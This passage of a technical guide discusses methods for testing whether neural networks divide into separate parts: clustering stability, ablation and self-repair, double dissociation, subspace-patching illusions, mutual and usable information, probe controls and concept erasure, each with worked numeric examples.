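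The random circuits used as the null must also match the real circuits in size. When Mahale compared circuits of equal size, 27 per cent of pairs of real circuits gave different descriptions, compared with 42 per cent of pairs of random ones. Pooling circuits of all sizes changed the figures to 73 per cent for real circuits and 68 per cent for random ones, which made the real circuits look less stable than chance. This happened because a random circuit with 1,000 or more connections touches every component, so all random circuits that large get the same description.

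### Measuring agreement between runs

A division that beats its null may still be one of many, so the next step is to repeat the clustering under different conditions and compare the results. The *adjusted Rand index* (ARI) does this by counting pairs of units. Let t be the number of pairs that are together in both partitions, p and q the numbers together in the first and second, and N the number of all pairs. Then

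ARI = (t − pq/N) / ((p + q)/2 − pq/N).

The term pq/N is the number of pairs expected by chance to be together in both partitions. The index is 1 for identical partitions and averages 0 for random ones with the same group sizes.

The ring shows why the adjustment matters. Its 150 nodes form 11,175 pairs. Making each clique its own group puts 300 of these pairs together, and merging the cliques two by two puts 675 together, including the same 300. The two partitions agree on 96.6 per cent of node pairs, mostly because both separate nodes from distant cliques, but their ARI is only 0.60. The two rival ways of pairing the cliques have the same Q, and the ARI between them is 0.41.

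No single ARI is good enough for every network, so it helps to compare the result with the ARI between runs on the null model. What a low value means depends on what changed between runs:

- **The algorithm's random seed.** The network and data are the same, so disagreement means that the algorithm is choosing between near-ties or getting stuck in poor solutions. Comparing the scores shows which.
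- **The sample of inputs.** Disagreement means that the division depends on the particular examples, and a larger sample may help. If results are stable for each type of prompt but differ between types, the network may use different parts for each.
- **The number of parts.** A low ARI may only mean that a larger number splits existing parts. To check, count how many pairs that are together in the finer partition stay together in the coarser one. In the ring, all 300 do. If many do not, the borders themselves have moved, and the chosen number needs a justification of its own.
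- **The method.** Lange and colleagues found that grouping by response and grouping by effect often disagree. Either division can still be useful, but a claim based on one does not carry over to the other.

Retraining the network from a new seed is also worthwhile, but the researcher cannot use the ARI to compare the two divisions directly, because neuron 12 in one network need not correspond to neuron 12 in the other. The researcher can first match units by their activity, or instead compare the number of parts and the tasks they affect. If these differ, the division describes one trained network and may not apply to others with the same design.

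Stable results can still be uninformative. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits built from large components recurred across examples of a task, but consisted largely of the same MLP blocks whatever the task. Circuits built from individual neurons were specific to their tasks but varied across examples.

### Units that change sides

An average ARI doesn't show which units cause the disagreement. To find them, the researcher can record how often each pair of units is put in the same part over, say, 100 runs. If the runs on the ring found both pairings equally often, two nodes in the same clique would always be together, and nodes in neighbouring cliques would be together half the time. Keeping only the pairs that are always together would recover the 30 cliques that maximising Q had missed. This works only if the runs find both pairings. An algorithm that breaks ties the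 same way every time will find only one of them, so its division will look perfectly stable even though the other is equally good.

A unit may switch parts between divisions because it serves both parts or because it hardly matters to either. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) notes that measures that count every connection equally can hide a stable core behind a changing periphery. A report on a partition should therefore list the unstable units and give their share of each task's total importance. If that share is large, later tests are worth running with these units first in one part and then in the other, because a separation that appears under only one assignment depends on an arbitrary choice.

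## Testing separation by removing one part at a time

A division can score better than its null model and barely change between runs even if its parts don't do separate jobs. The direct test is to remove one part at a time and measure what the network can no longer do. The results are easy to misread because they depend on what replaces the removed part and on how the rest of the network responds.

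### What replaces the missing part

Later layers still read from a part after it is removed, so the researcher has to put something in its place. *Zero ablation* sets the part's activity to zero. This assumes that zero is a neutral value, which is false for a neuron whose activation is always close to 5. *Mean ablation* substitutes the part's average activity over many inputs. It removes the variation but keeps any constant signal, and it assumes that the network can handle a set of averages. *Resample ablation* copies the part's activity from another input. The copied values are realistic, but the result depends on which input supplied them. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) drew replacements from 15 other prompts and found that the effect varied substantially between them.

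Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all three on one scale. They pair each true statement with a false one that differs only in the claim it makes. If a unit's activation is a on the statement being tested and a′ on its partner, setting the unit to v gives a dose of

λ = (2v − a − a′) / (a − a′).

A dose of 1 leaves the unit unchanged, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 gives the unit its value for the opposite statement.

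Suppose a unit has an activation of 6 on true statements and 4 on false ones. Setting it to zero gives a dose of −5 on a true statement and 5 on a false one, so either way the unit signals "false" five times as strongly as it normally would. Mean ablation gives a dose of 0 if half the statements are true. If three quarters are true, the mean is 5.5 and half the signal remains on a true statement. Resampling gives a dose of 1 if the replacement activation comes from a statement with the same truth value and −1 if it doesn't, so many draws change nothing.

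Mean and resample ablation are usually safer than zero ablation. Different results between methods can reveal a nearly constant signal, as they did for Yavuz's 12 neurons for capital cities.

### Filling in the damage matrix

The damage matrix has a row for each removed part and a column for each task. Here is an invented example, in percentage points of accuracy lost:

| Removed | Task A | Task B |
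|---|---|---|
| Part A (100 units) | 40 | 9 |
| Part B (100 units) | 7 | 35 |
| Shared units (100) | 38 | 41 |
| 100 random units (average) | 6 | 5 |

Removing any 100 units does some harm, so the losses in the last row should be subtracted from those in the other rows. This leaves part A with losses of 34 points on task A and 4 on task B, and part B with losses of 1 and 30. The random sets should come from the same layers as the parts and be about as active, because removing 100 nearly silent neurons would do too little harm for a fair comparison. The spread of the random sets' losses matters as well as the average. If removing one random set in ten lowers the task B score by at least 9 points, the 9-point loss from removing part A is unremarkable.

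A stricter control also matches the amount of damage. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) searched 5,000 random sets of three attention heads for the 16 most similar to a known set in their depth in the network, how much removing them harmed the model and how much it changed the output. Comparing these sets with the known one separates the effect of removing the known heads from the effect of damaging the model that much.

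Units that every task needs get their own row in the matrix. If the researcher assigned them to part A, removing A would severely impair performance on both tasks, making the parts look entangled. Leaving these units out would hide what the tasks share.

The off-diagonal entries (9 and 7 before the subtraction) test separation, and estimating them precisely takes a lot of data. If task B has 500 questions and removing part A turns 60 right answers wrong and 15 wrong answers right, the loss is 9 points, with a 95 per cent margin of about 3.3 either way. The net loss of 4 points could be anything from 0.7 to 7.3, before counting the uncertainty in the random average. Narrowing the margin to one point would take about 5,500 questions. The number of changed answers, here 75, is also worth reporting, because gains and losses can cancel out. Tracking the model's score for the right answer can reveal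 influence too weak to change any answers.

A ratio of own-task damage to other-task damage hides most of this. For part B the ratio is 30 to 1, but it would be 60 to 1 if the random loss on task A were 6.5 points instead of 6. Saha and colleagues' dissociation index avoids this sensitivity by subtracting instead of dividing, but it still reduces the whole matrix to one number.

### Necessary or sufficient

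Switching a part off tests whether a task needs it, and leaving only that part on tests whether it is enough. The results can differ. If a task needs several parts working in sequence, removing any one of them breaks it, but none can do it alone. If two parts contain copies of the same mechanism, either can do the task alone, so removing just one doesn't break it.

Golechha and colleagues ran both tests on the networks they had trained to form clusters. Their clustered GPT-2 failed on about 80 per cent of the test items when only one cluster of layer 5 was left on, whichever cluster it was. When one cluster was enough for an item, usually only one or two of the four could handle it alone. In an ordinary model fine-tuned on the same text, three or four clusters could each handle a large share of the items, which suggests redundancy.

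Failing this test is weak evidence against a part. Golechha and colleagues set all the other clusters to zero, and a part may fail because this puts the network in such an abnormal state or because it removes the shared units. A fairer test keeps the shared units on and holds the rest at their average activations. Passing can also mislead, because the residual stream carries information past the layer, so the network may still perform the task with every part of the layer off. Turning off the whole layer shows whether it can.

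### Double dissociation

If removing part A hurts task A more than task B, task A may just be harder, so that any damage would affect it more. But if removing part B hurts task B more than task A, difficulty alone can't explain both results, because it would make task A suffer more each time. Neuropsychologists developed this argument to interpret brain damage. For example, some patients have more trouble reading abstract words than concrete ones, and others have the opposite problem. The traditional conclusion is that separate modules handle the two kinds of word.

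Plaut (1995), in *Double dissociation without modularity*, produced both deficits by damaging an artificial network that had no separate module for concrete or abstract words. *Commentary on Thomas* explains that the network learned to get from a word's spelling to its meaning using both feed-forward and recurrent connections. Concrete words had more features of meaning, so they made better use of the recurrent connections and depended less on the feed-forward ones. Damage to the feed-forward connections therefore hurt abstract words more, and damage to the recurrent connections hurt concrete words more.

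The double dissociation detected a real difference between the two sets of connections. But it would be a mistake to call one set the abstract-word module and the other the concrete-word module, because the network used both sets for both kinds of word, to different degrees. Testing concrete words with few features might have exposed this mistake, since they should behave more like abstract words.

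Chance can also produce a double dissociation. Random damage to either set of connections in Plaut's network could cause either deficit. Juola and Plunkett (2000), in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, found apparent double dissociations in a network with a single route and mechanism, and attributed them to the tails of a bell curve. Suppose that removing 100 random units lowers the score on each of two tasks by 10 points on average, with a standard deviation of 4, and that the two losses are independent. Out of 1,000 random sets, about 23 will lower the score on task A by at least 11.3 points more than on task B, and about 23 will do the reverse. Someone who reports one set from each group will have a textbook double dissociation, but no evidence that the two tasks depend on separate parts of the network.

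*Double Dissociation in Artificial Neural Networks* raises the question of whether results from small damaged networks carry over to larger ones. Chance differences between parts should shrink as the parts grow, because the quirks of individual units average out, but a search through enough candidate sets will still find extreme differences. To guard against this, researchers can choose the parts first and then test them on new inputs.

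Removing one part at a time may not reveal a network's modules, even if it has them. *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes* describes systematic damage to a simple electrical system and argues that double dissociations in a modular system typically do not reveal its modules.

A double dissociation that is stronger than in random controls and holds on new inputs shows that two tasks depend on two parts to different degrees, and that a difference in difficulty between the tasks cannot explain this. It doesn't show that the parts are isolated or that the task names describe what they do. For example, Csordás and colleagues found a double dissociation between two sets of weights that both did addition. Nick Chater, a cognitive scientist, argues that researchers must judge each case individually and alongside other evidence, which seems right for artificial networks too.

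### Redundant parts

A zero in the damage matrix may mean only that another part compensated for the one removed. For example, parts A and B might send the same signal to part C, which needs only one copy. Removing either A or B does no damage, but removing both makes C fail at its task. Testing one part at a time would suggest that C needs neither, although it constantly receives signals from both. Testing pairs would reveal the dependence, but with 100 parts that takes 4,950 runs, and testing groups of three takes 161,700.

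In a well-studied task, GPT-2 small should complete "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three attention heads help write that name to the output. The model scores "Mary" 2.57 higher than "John", and Gong and colleagues report that removing the three heads changes this gap by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing all eleven heads together does 1.9 times as much damage as the total from removing each one alone.

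To find such backups without testing every pair, Gong and colleagues remove a known part S and see which other components have become more important:

growth(u) = effect of removing u without S − effect of removing u with S present.

This takes two runs per candidate and two reference runs. For the other 141 heads in GPT-2 small, that is 284 runs, whereas testing every pair of heads would take 10,296. Gong and colleagues then measured how often a known backup ranked above another head, where 0.5 is chance. Ranking by growth scored 0.94, and the best method that examined only the intact model scored 0.67. When they removed the matched random sets instead of the three heads, the score fell to about 0.40, so the growth depended on which heads were missing, not only on how badly the model was damaged.

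However, the researcher has to supply S, and repeating the procedure for each of 100 parts means testing all 4,950 pairs. The procedure makes most sense for the few pairs that a claim of separation depends on.

### Self-repair

These backups are an example of *self-repair*, in which later layers make up for some of the loss when a part is removed. McGrath and colleagues studied it in a language model with 7 billion parameters, using 1,209 factual prompts. They compared each layer's *direct effect* with the *total effect* of removing it. The direct effect is what the layer adds to the score of the model's top answer while everything else stays fixed, and the total effect also includes the resulting changes in later layers. Self-repair was strongest in the middle layers, where it restored about 70 per cent of the lost score.

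Some of the compensation came from a later attention layer that contributed more than before. The rest came from late MLP layers that normally lower the top answer's score but now lowered it less. Earlier researchers had suggested that models learn to compensate because of dropout, but this model was trained without dropout.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) studies single attention heads on ordinary text. It defines self-repair as the change in the correct token's score minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Self-repair varied widely between tokens and was sometimes larger than the head's contribution, so removing the head improved the prediction. A modest average drop in score can therefore include some inputs where the model compensated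 fully and others where it hardly compensated.

Some of the repair comes from *layer normalisation* rather than from any later head or neuron. Before computing its final scores, a transformer divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, which makes the divisor smaller and magnifies everything left in the stream. If the right token's score is 15 and the missing head contributed 0.5, a magnification of 2 per cent gives 14.5 × 1.02 = 14.79, and the score falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this makes up for around 30 per cent of a head's direct effect, but they treat the figure as a rough indication. For the true-or-false task, Ahmad and colleagues put normalisation's share of the response at no more than 4.5 per cent.

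Ahmad and colleagues also argue that the later unit already counteracts the earlier one, rather than lying dormant as a backup until something breaks. Removing the earlier unit ends this offset. If an early unit adds 1 to a score and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the early unit also ends the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3 and the other 0.7 looks like repair.

To test whether later units act as a backup that switches on or as a standing counterweight, researchers changed the early signal in steps. A backup should respond abruptly, and a counterweight should respond in proportion. In four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, 68 of 81 later units responded roughly linearly, and 52 of those were counterweights. But the researchers selected units that write words for truth or falsehood, so these fractions may not hold elsewhere, and the response is linear only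 within the normal range of activity.

Repair can also involve many components. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten heads from GPT-2 XL and attributed 0.51 of the 0.97 points of repair to heads and MLP layers that were neither removed nor in a known set of suppressing heads. Some compensation also appeared in Pythia-410M when the heads stayed in place but their weights were stored less precisely, so zero ablation cannot be the only cause of compensation.

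Self-repair matters for a claim of separation whichever account is right. Apart from the effect of normalisation, a later part can respond to a removal only if the removed part influences it, directly or through other parts. The response is therefore cross-talk, even if the damage matrix has a zero for that pair. One way to detect it is to record how each remaining part's activity changes. Another is to hold the later parts at their normal activity during the ablation, so that they cannot compensate, and measure the damage again. After removing the three heads from GPT-2 small, Gong and colleagues held the backups they had found at their normal output, and the gap between the two names shrank sharply.

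### Effects that ablation creates

Ablation can also damage a task that the ablated part doesn't normally affect. Suppose a unit in part A has an activation h that is always between 8 and 10 on real inputs, and a neuron in part B computes ReLU(5 − h), which is then always zero. Setting h to zero raises the neuron's activation to 5, and this may hurt performance on task B even though part A had no effect on it before. Mean or resample ablation would keep h between 8 and 10, so the neuron would stay at zero.

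Mean ablation and resampling can also create combinations of activations that never occur naturally. For example, if two units always have the same activation, resampling only one can make them differ. Rushing and Nanda measured the normalising factor in Pythia-160M on the tokens where one head mattered most. It fell on every token when they set the head's output to zero, on 98.75 per cent of tokens with mean ablation and on 90.66 per cent with resampling. They recommend avoiding zero ablation or keeping the normalising factor fixed.

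*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) uses a network with three hidden units to illustrate a further problem with interventions on subspaces. For an input x, the units h₁, h₂ and h₃ hold x, 0 and x, and the output is 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The first unit varies with x but has no connection to the output. The second could change the output but is always zero, so Makelov and colleagues call it dormant.

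If we run the network on 1 and patch in the activity from an input of 5, but only along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, the hidden state changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The output changes because variation in the disconnected first unit has activated the dormant second unit. The third unit, which normally carries the input to the output, still holds 1. This result could be mistaken for evidence that the patch found where the network stores its input.

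Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 small. They searched one MLP layer for a direction that encodes which of two names comes first. Patching that direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7 per cent, but patching the whole layer increased it by 8 per cent. After they removed the component of the direction that could not affect the layer's output, the reduction fell to 13.5 per cent.

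Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that this last test also rejects good explanations. In the three-unit network, the third unit's direction is (0, 0, 1). Removing the component that cannot affect the output leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along this gives 1.8 instead of 5. The test therefore rejects the unit that Makelov and colleagues consider the right answer. Wu and colleagues also note that the direction in GPT-2 small changed the predicted name in only 4.2 per cent of cases, which they regard as a failure to find any relevant structure.

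The first objection is a good reason not to rely on that test alone. The second is less convincing, because one component can shift the scores substantially without changing the answer by itself. Neither objection explains why one direction should have a large effect when the layer containing it has almost none.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, turn this comparison into a general check. They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of patching perpendicular parts of a state add up to the effect of patching the whole state. If one direction moves the answer by 3 and the whole state moves it by 1, the remaining directions must move it by about −2. Methods that train a direction to have the largest possible effect tend to find directions like this one. In a small Qwen model judging a film review, a direction trained this way moved the answer 2.98 times as far as the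 whole final state did. Training directions to match the whole state's effect removed most of the excess.

Tanyel and Ayvaz also examined 4,630 locations across six small models where patching the whole state had no significant effect. At 4,300 of them, patching only a trained direction had an effect, though usually a small one. So if a search chose a subspace for its effect on the output, some of the apparent effect may come from the search.

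Their check only compares the size of a direction's effect with that of the whole state, so it cannot show whether the network uses the direction. In the three-unit network, the misleading direction passes because the two effects are the same. A direction in GPT-2 small's residual stream fails because its effect is 140.7 per cent, against 123.6 per cent for the whole state, even though Makelov and colleagues had other evidence that the model uses it.

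### Follow-up tests

| Misleading result | Follow-up test |
|---|---|
| Every part seems to matter for every task | Subtract the damage from matched random sets, and give shared units their own row |
| Removing part A seems to spare task B | Check how many answers changed, how part B's activity changed, and whether the margin of error allows a leak |
| Removing either of two parts does nothing | Remove both, then leave each on without the other |
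| A part with a large direct effect seems unimportant | Repeat the ablation with later parts held at their normal activity |
| A part seems insufficient by itself | Hold the other parts at their averages instead of zero, and keep the shared units on |
| A part seems sufficient by itself | Switch off the whole layer and see whether the task survives anyway |
| A double dissociation appears between parts that a search selected | Test the same parts on new inputs, and run the same search on a null model |
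| A double dissociation suggests one part per task | Vary other properties of the inputs, such as the number of features in Plaut's words |
| Damage appears only with zero ablation | Use mean and resample ablation, and keep the normalising factor fixed |
| Patching a learned subspace changes the answer | Patch the whole state, and check whether the subspace relies on a dormant direction |

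## Measuring the information that one part holds about another's task

Ablation shows whether one part depends on another, but not what information passes between them, and it misses information that a part holds but doesn't use. Information theory can measure in bits how much one quantity reveals about another, but its standard measure, mutual information, is poor at detecting leakage. The alternatives depend on which interventions or probes a researcher chooses.

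### Shared information without communication

*Mutual information* compares how often two values occur together with how often they would do so if they were unrelated. For the activities b and c of parts B and C, it is

I(B;C) = Σ P(b,c) log₂ [P(b,c) / (P(b)P(c))],

where the sum runs over all pairs of values. It is 0 when the parts are independent, and 1 bit when both always give the same answer to an evenly split yes-or-no question.

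Suppose a network counts ducks and shadows in pictures that contain at most one of each. Half the pictures have a duck and half have a shadow. Ducks cast shadows, so the two counts match in 90 per cent of pictures. One part of the network counts ducks, another counts shadows, and no connection joins them. The mutual information between their counts is still 0.53 bits, because ducks and shadows tend to appear together in the pictures.

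Subtracting the information that both parts get from the input overcorrects. In an ordinary network, the input fully determines the activity of every part, so the information two parts share beyond the input is always zero. For example, suppose the input is a number, B divides it by three, and C adds B's result to the input. An input of 12 gives 4 in B and 16 in C. C relies on B, but the adjusted measure is zero because anyone who knows the input could work out B's result.

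### Infinite values and bin sizes

Continuous activations cause a separate problem. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2018) shows that in a deterministic network whose neurons use a strictly increasing function such as tanh, the mutual information between the input and a layer is infinite if the inputs vary continuously. If there are finitely many inputs, it is the same constant for almost all choices of weights. The layer can store every detail of the input in arbitrarily fine differences between activations. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) extends the result to leaky ReLU, a variant of ReLU that shrinks negative sums instead of zeroing them.

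The mutual information between two parts of a network, B and C, can be at its maximum whatever the two parts compute. Suppose a dataset has 4,096 equally likely inputs, and each one produces a different activity pattern in B and a different one in C. Either pattern then identifies the input, and therefore the pattern in the other part, so the mutual information is 12 bits, the maximum for this dataset.

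Researchers often avoid this problem by *binning*, which sorts activations into ranges and treats all values in a range as equal. The estimate then depends on the width of the bins. Goldfeld and colleagues recalculated the estimates for a published network with 4,096 inputs. With small enough bins, the estimates reached the full 12 bits. With larger bins, they changed during training, although the true value could not change. *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (2020) describes the opposite extreme, where the bins are wider than the gaps between clusters of activations, most of the data falls into one bin, and the estimate is close to zero. Goldfeld and colleagues conclude that a binned estimate tracks how tightly the activations cluster.

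They propose adding random noise to every neuron, which masks the finest differences and makes the quantity finite. A little noise hardly affected accuracy. An image classifier made about 50 errors without noise, 51 when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1, and about 2,200 at 0.5. But the number of samples needed for a good estimate grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Their theorem requires 4 billion samples to guarantee an error within 10 per cent of the range of one plot. They used 4 million, after checking that adding more did not change the result. The researcher must also choose the noise level, which determines how fine a difference still counts as information.

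### Setting one part's activity independently of the input

A proposal from 2022 measures how C responds when someone sets B's activity independently of the input:

Σ P(b) P(c | do(B = b)) log₂ [P(c | do(B = b)) / P(c)].

Here do(B = b) means that the researcher forces B to take the value b, whatever the input. The researcher first runs the network normally and records how often B and C take each value. The researcher then runs the same inputs again, replaces B's activity with values drawn from that record, and observes C. The formula compares C's responses to each forced value of B with C's usual responses, and averages the difference over the values that B normally takes.

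This measure is resample ablation with the result expressed in bits. It gives sensible answers in both of the earlier examples. Forcing the duck counter to a different value leaves the shadow counter unchanged, so the measure is zero. Forcing B to hold the wrong third of a number changes the sum in C, so the measure is positive.

The formula can fail when the effect of B depends on the input. Suppose the input is a coin flip, B copies it, and C is 1 if the copy differs from the original and 0 otherwise. In normal runs, C is always 0. When a researcher sets B at random, C is 1 half the time, so the formula divides by the normal probability of C being 1, which is zero, and gives infinity. Taking P(c) from the runs where B is random gives 0 bits, because C is 1 half the time whether B is 0 or 1, even though changing B always changes C. Comparing C's responses to different values of B on the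 same input gives the right answer, 1 bit.

The proposal also uses the measure to find parts. It would calculate the exchange for every way of splitting the network in two, choose the split with the least exchange, and divide the average exchange by that minimum to get a modularity score. A network of 100 neurons has about 6 × 10²⁹ such splits. The proposal describes this search as infeasible for a real network, and suggests sampling splits at random or searching with a substitute measure that needs less computation. Testing a single boundary avoids the search, but the researcher still has to estimate probabilities for whole patterns of activity. If each neuron's activity is sorted into ten bins, 100 neurons have 10¹⁰⁰ possible patterns.

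The proposal includes no proof that the formula is right, and at publication the formula had been tried only on a thought experiment about coin tosses. The proposal left open which values to give B and how often. It also had no settled way to handle parts that span several layers and influence each other in both directions, and it expressed doubt about whether neurons were the right units.

### Information that a reader can use

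Probes avoid estimating whole distributions by asking a narrower question, namely how well a particular kind of reader can predict the answer from a part's activity. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give this a formal definition. Let V be a family of readers, such as all linear classifiers. The usable information that activity X holds about a label Y is

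I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X).

H_V(Y|X) is the lowest average penalty any reader in V can achieve when given X, where the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability the reader assigned to the correct label. H_V(Y) is the lowest average penalty without X. For an evenly split yes-or-no label, H_V(Y) is 1 bit. If the best reader is right 80 per cent of the time and always assigns its answer a probability of 80 per cent, H_V(Y|X) is 0.72 bits, and the usable information is 0.28 bits.

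Xu and colleagues illustrate the difference between mutual information and usable information with encrypted messages. In principle, the messages reveal an opponent's plans completely, but a reader who cannot break the code learns nothing. Decrypting them adds no mutual information but creates usable information. Similarly, a probe can find more usable information in a later layer than in an earlier one, even though all of the later layer's information comes from the earlier one.

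How much usable information B holds about A's task therefore depends on the probe. Suppose B has two neurons that are each 0 or 1 at random, and the answer to A's task is 1 when exactly one of them is active. The usable information is zero for linear probes, and one trained in the usual way gives the answer 1 a probability of 50 per cent on every input. A small MLP can read the answer perfectly. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out more generally that a highly nonlinear code can contain a lot of information but little that is usable.

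A linear probe can miss information that a later layer could use, because the rest of the network is usually nonlinear. But a very powerful probe may succeed by doing the task itself, as Béna and Goodman's readout did when one half of a network had random weights. Running the same probe on an untrained copy of the network shows how much of the probe's success doesn't depend on what the network learned.

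Correlated labels are also a problem for probes. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates what one label already reveals about another from what the network's activity adds. Its medical example uses 19,237 chest X-rays. The task is to detect a collapsed lung, and the sensitive fact is whether the patient has a chest tube. Doctors use these tubes to treat collapsed lungs, so 88 per cent of the X-rays with a tube show a collapsed lung, compared with 11 per cent of those without.

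They score readers by *AUC*, the chance that a reader ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing. Someone who knows only the diagnosis can already detect tubes with an AUC of

½ + (0.88 − 0.11)/2 ≈ 0.89.

A probe that scores 0.85 on the whole dataset may therefore be using only the diagnosis. It may also be using other information but making poor use of the diagnosis, so a score below 0.89 does not rule out a leak. The better test compares X-rays that share a diagnosis, where any score reliably above 0.5 must come from information other than the diagnosis. For the duck counter, this means probing for shadows separately among pictures with a duck and pictures without one.

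### Controls for a probe

A probe may find nothing because it is a bad probe or because the part it tests contains no information at all. Pan (2026), in *Reduced latent leakage does not reliably predict lower likelihood bias*, checked for both problems in networks that classify particle collisions. One network had to distinguish collisions that produced a Higgs boson from similar background events. Pan divided its representation into a physics branch, which makes this decision, and a nuisance branch, which should record only which of five altered versions of the data, or *domains*, an event came from.

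The leak to look for is physics information in the nuisance branch. A probe for it had an AUC of 0.961 in an undivided network, where one representation served both purposes, and 0.593 in the divided one. The network's own AUC on the physics task stayed at about 0.989. Three controls help to interpret the drop:

- **Shuffled labels.** A probe for the domain was right 24.7 per cent of the time. After Pan shuffled the domain labels, the figure was 20.0 per cent, which is what guessing among five domains would give. The nuisance branch therefore contains some domain information. This is not a leak, because the branch is supposed to hold it.
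- **A planted signal.** Pan added an explicit code for the domain to the activity, and the probe then scored 100 per cent, so it can find domain information when the information is easy to read.
- **A check for collapse.** A branch whose activity never changes would pass any leakage test. The nuisance branch had an *effective rank* of about 6.3, which means roughly that its activity varied along six dimensions, so it had not collapsed.

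The probe's perfect score on an explicit code does not show that it would find a faint or nonlinear signal, because an explicit code is the easiest kind to find. Planting signals of decreasing strength would show where the probe starts to fail. The domain probe also scored 23.8 per cent on the representation Pan started from, so the new branch barely improved on it. The branch contains some information, but there is little evidence that it does the job Pan assigned to it.

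Pan then tested whether a smaller leak made the network more useful for physics. In a second task, recognising sprays of particles from top quarks, physicists would use the network's scores to estimate the strength of a signal. Pan measured the largest error in this estimate, called the *bias*, when the data contained distortions that the statistical model did not allow for. Across 18 models, leakage and bias were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.036. Pan fixed the rules for a final test before opening a new batch of data:

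| Random seed | Change in leakage (AUC) | Bias, undivided network | Bias, divided network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | −0.336 | 0.0134 | 0.0224 |
| 42 | −0.319 | 0.0048 | 0.0146 |
| 43 | −0.318 | 0.0091 | 0.0055 |

Leakage fell sharply with all three seeds, but the bias rose with two of them. Pan suggests that a probe summarises the whole branch, while the bias can depend on small errors in a few ranges of the score. The physics decision also uses only the physics branch, so information in the nuisance branch cannot directly affect the estimate. Three seeds are too few to show that dividing the network generally increases the bias, and Pan limits the conclusion to this procedure. But anyone reducing leakage to gain some other benefit still needs to measure that benefit directly.

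### Erasing information to see whether it matters

A probe shows what a part contains, and *concept erasure* can test whether the network uses it. The researcher removes the information from the activity, lets the network continue, and measures what changes. *LEACE* (2023) presents a method of the same name that removes everything a linear reader could use. It rests on a theorem that no linear reader can beat a constant guess, under any of the standard (convex) penalties, exactly when the average activity is the same for every label. The method takes three steps:

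1. *Whiten* the activity by subtracting its average and transforming it so that it varies equally in all directions.
2. Remove the directions in which the activity varies with the label.
3. Undo the whitening.

LEACE changes the activity less on average than any other linear transformation that achieves this (with a constant shift allowed). Keeping the change small makes it less likely that a drop in performance comes from damage to other information. To erase 18 parts of speech from BERT, an older language model, LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while an earlier method removed 360 and still left some of the information readable.

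Erasing part-of-speech information from one layer at a time had the largest effect at layer 11, although linear probes read that information best from earlier layers. A model therefore does not necessarily rely on information in the layer where it is easiest to read. Similarly, a probe may easily tell two domains apart in a language model even if removing either one damages the other.

In a second experiment, erasing information about parts of speech from every layer of Meta's LLaMA 7B raised its prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. Removing the same number of random dimensions left the error at 0.69. A cruder erasure method raised the error to 3.24, so a researcher who used only that method would have greatly overestimated how much the model depends on information about parts of speech.

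To apply the same test across a boundary, the researcher erases the answer to A's task from part B's activity and checks whether B gets worse at its own task. If B gets worse, and removing random dimensions has no such effect, B was probably using the information. If B does not get worse, it may still have been using the information in a nonlinear form. In the example where A's answer is 1 when exactly one of two neurons is active, the average activity is already the same for both answers, so LEACE changes nothing and an MLP can still recover the answer perfectly. *LEACE* conjectures that a researcher cannot hide information from every nonlinear model without destroying other information, unless they know in detail how the data arose.

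The guarantee also covers only the data used to fit the eraser. A fully trained linear probe must score exactly 0.5 on that data, so the score is not evidence of anything, as He and colleagues point out. On new data, a linear probe may find traces that the eraser did not remove.

Erasure can create a new leak when the two tasks are correlated. In the duck example, 90 per cent of pictures with a shadow have a duck, compared with 10 per cent of those without. Suppose the duck counter's output averages 1 for pictures with a duck and 0 for the rest, so that it averages 0.9 for pictures with a shadow and 0.1 for those without. If the eraser subtracts 0.8 from the output whenever there is a shadow, both averages become 0.1. But among pictures with a duck, the output now averages 0.2 with a shadow and 1 without. Anyone who knows that a picture contains a duck can use the output to help tell whether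 it also has a shadow.

He and colleagues prove that this conflict is unavoidable. If two labels are correlated and the activity keeps a linear signal for the first, erasing the second across the whole dataset leaves the second linearly readable within at least one group of examples with the same first label. In their X-rays, chest tubes were still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis after erasure, even though a probe on the erased activity was worse at finding tubes than the diagnosis alone. Their alternative removes only the differences within each group. This keeps the duck counter intact, but a shadow can still be predicted from the presence of a duck.

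### When a leak may be useful

A *concept bottleneck model* is meant to limit what information passes from one part to the next. It might first predict named concepts in a photograph of a bird, such as black wings, and then identify the species from those predictions alone. Information leaks when a concept's representation carries more than the concept. For example, if the model scores "black wings" at 0.91 for crows and 0.97 for ravens, the score reveals the species as well as the wing colour.

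*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) defines two kinds of leakage. In *inter-concept leakage*, a concept's representation contains more information about another concept than the first concept's true label does. In *task leakage*, the representation contains more information about the final answer than the concept's true label does. Comparing with the true labels removes the effect of ordinary correlations, such as black wings often going with black tails. Both definitions use mutual information, so in practice researchers have to estimate the leakage or use a substitute measure.

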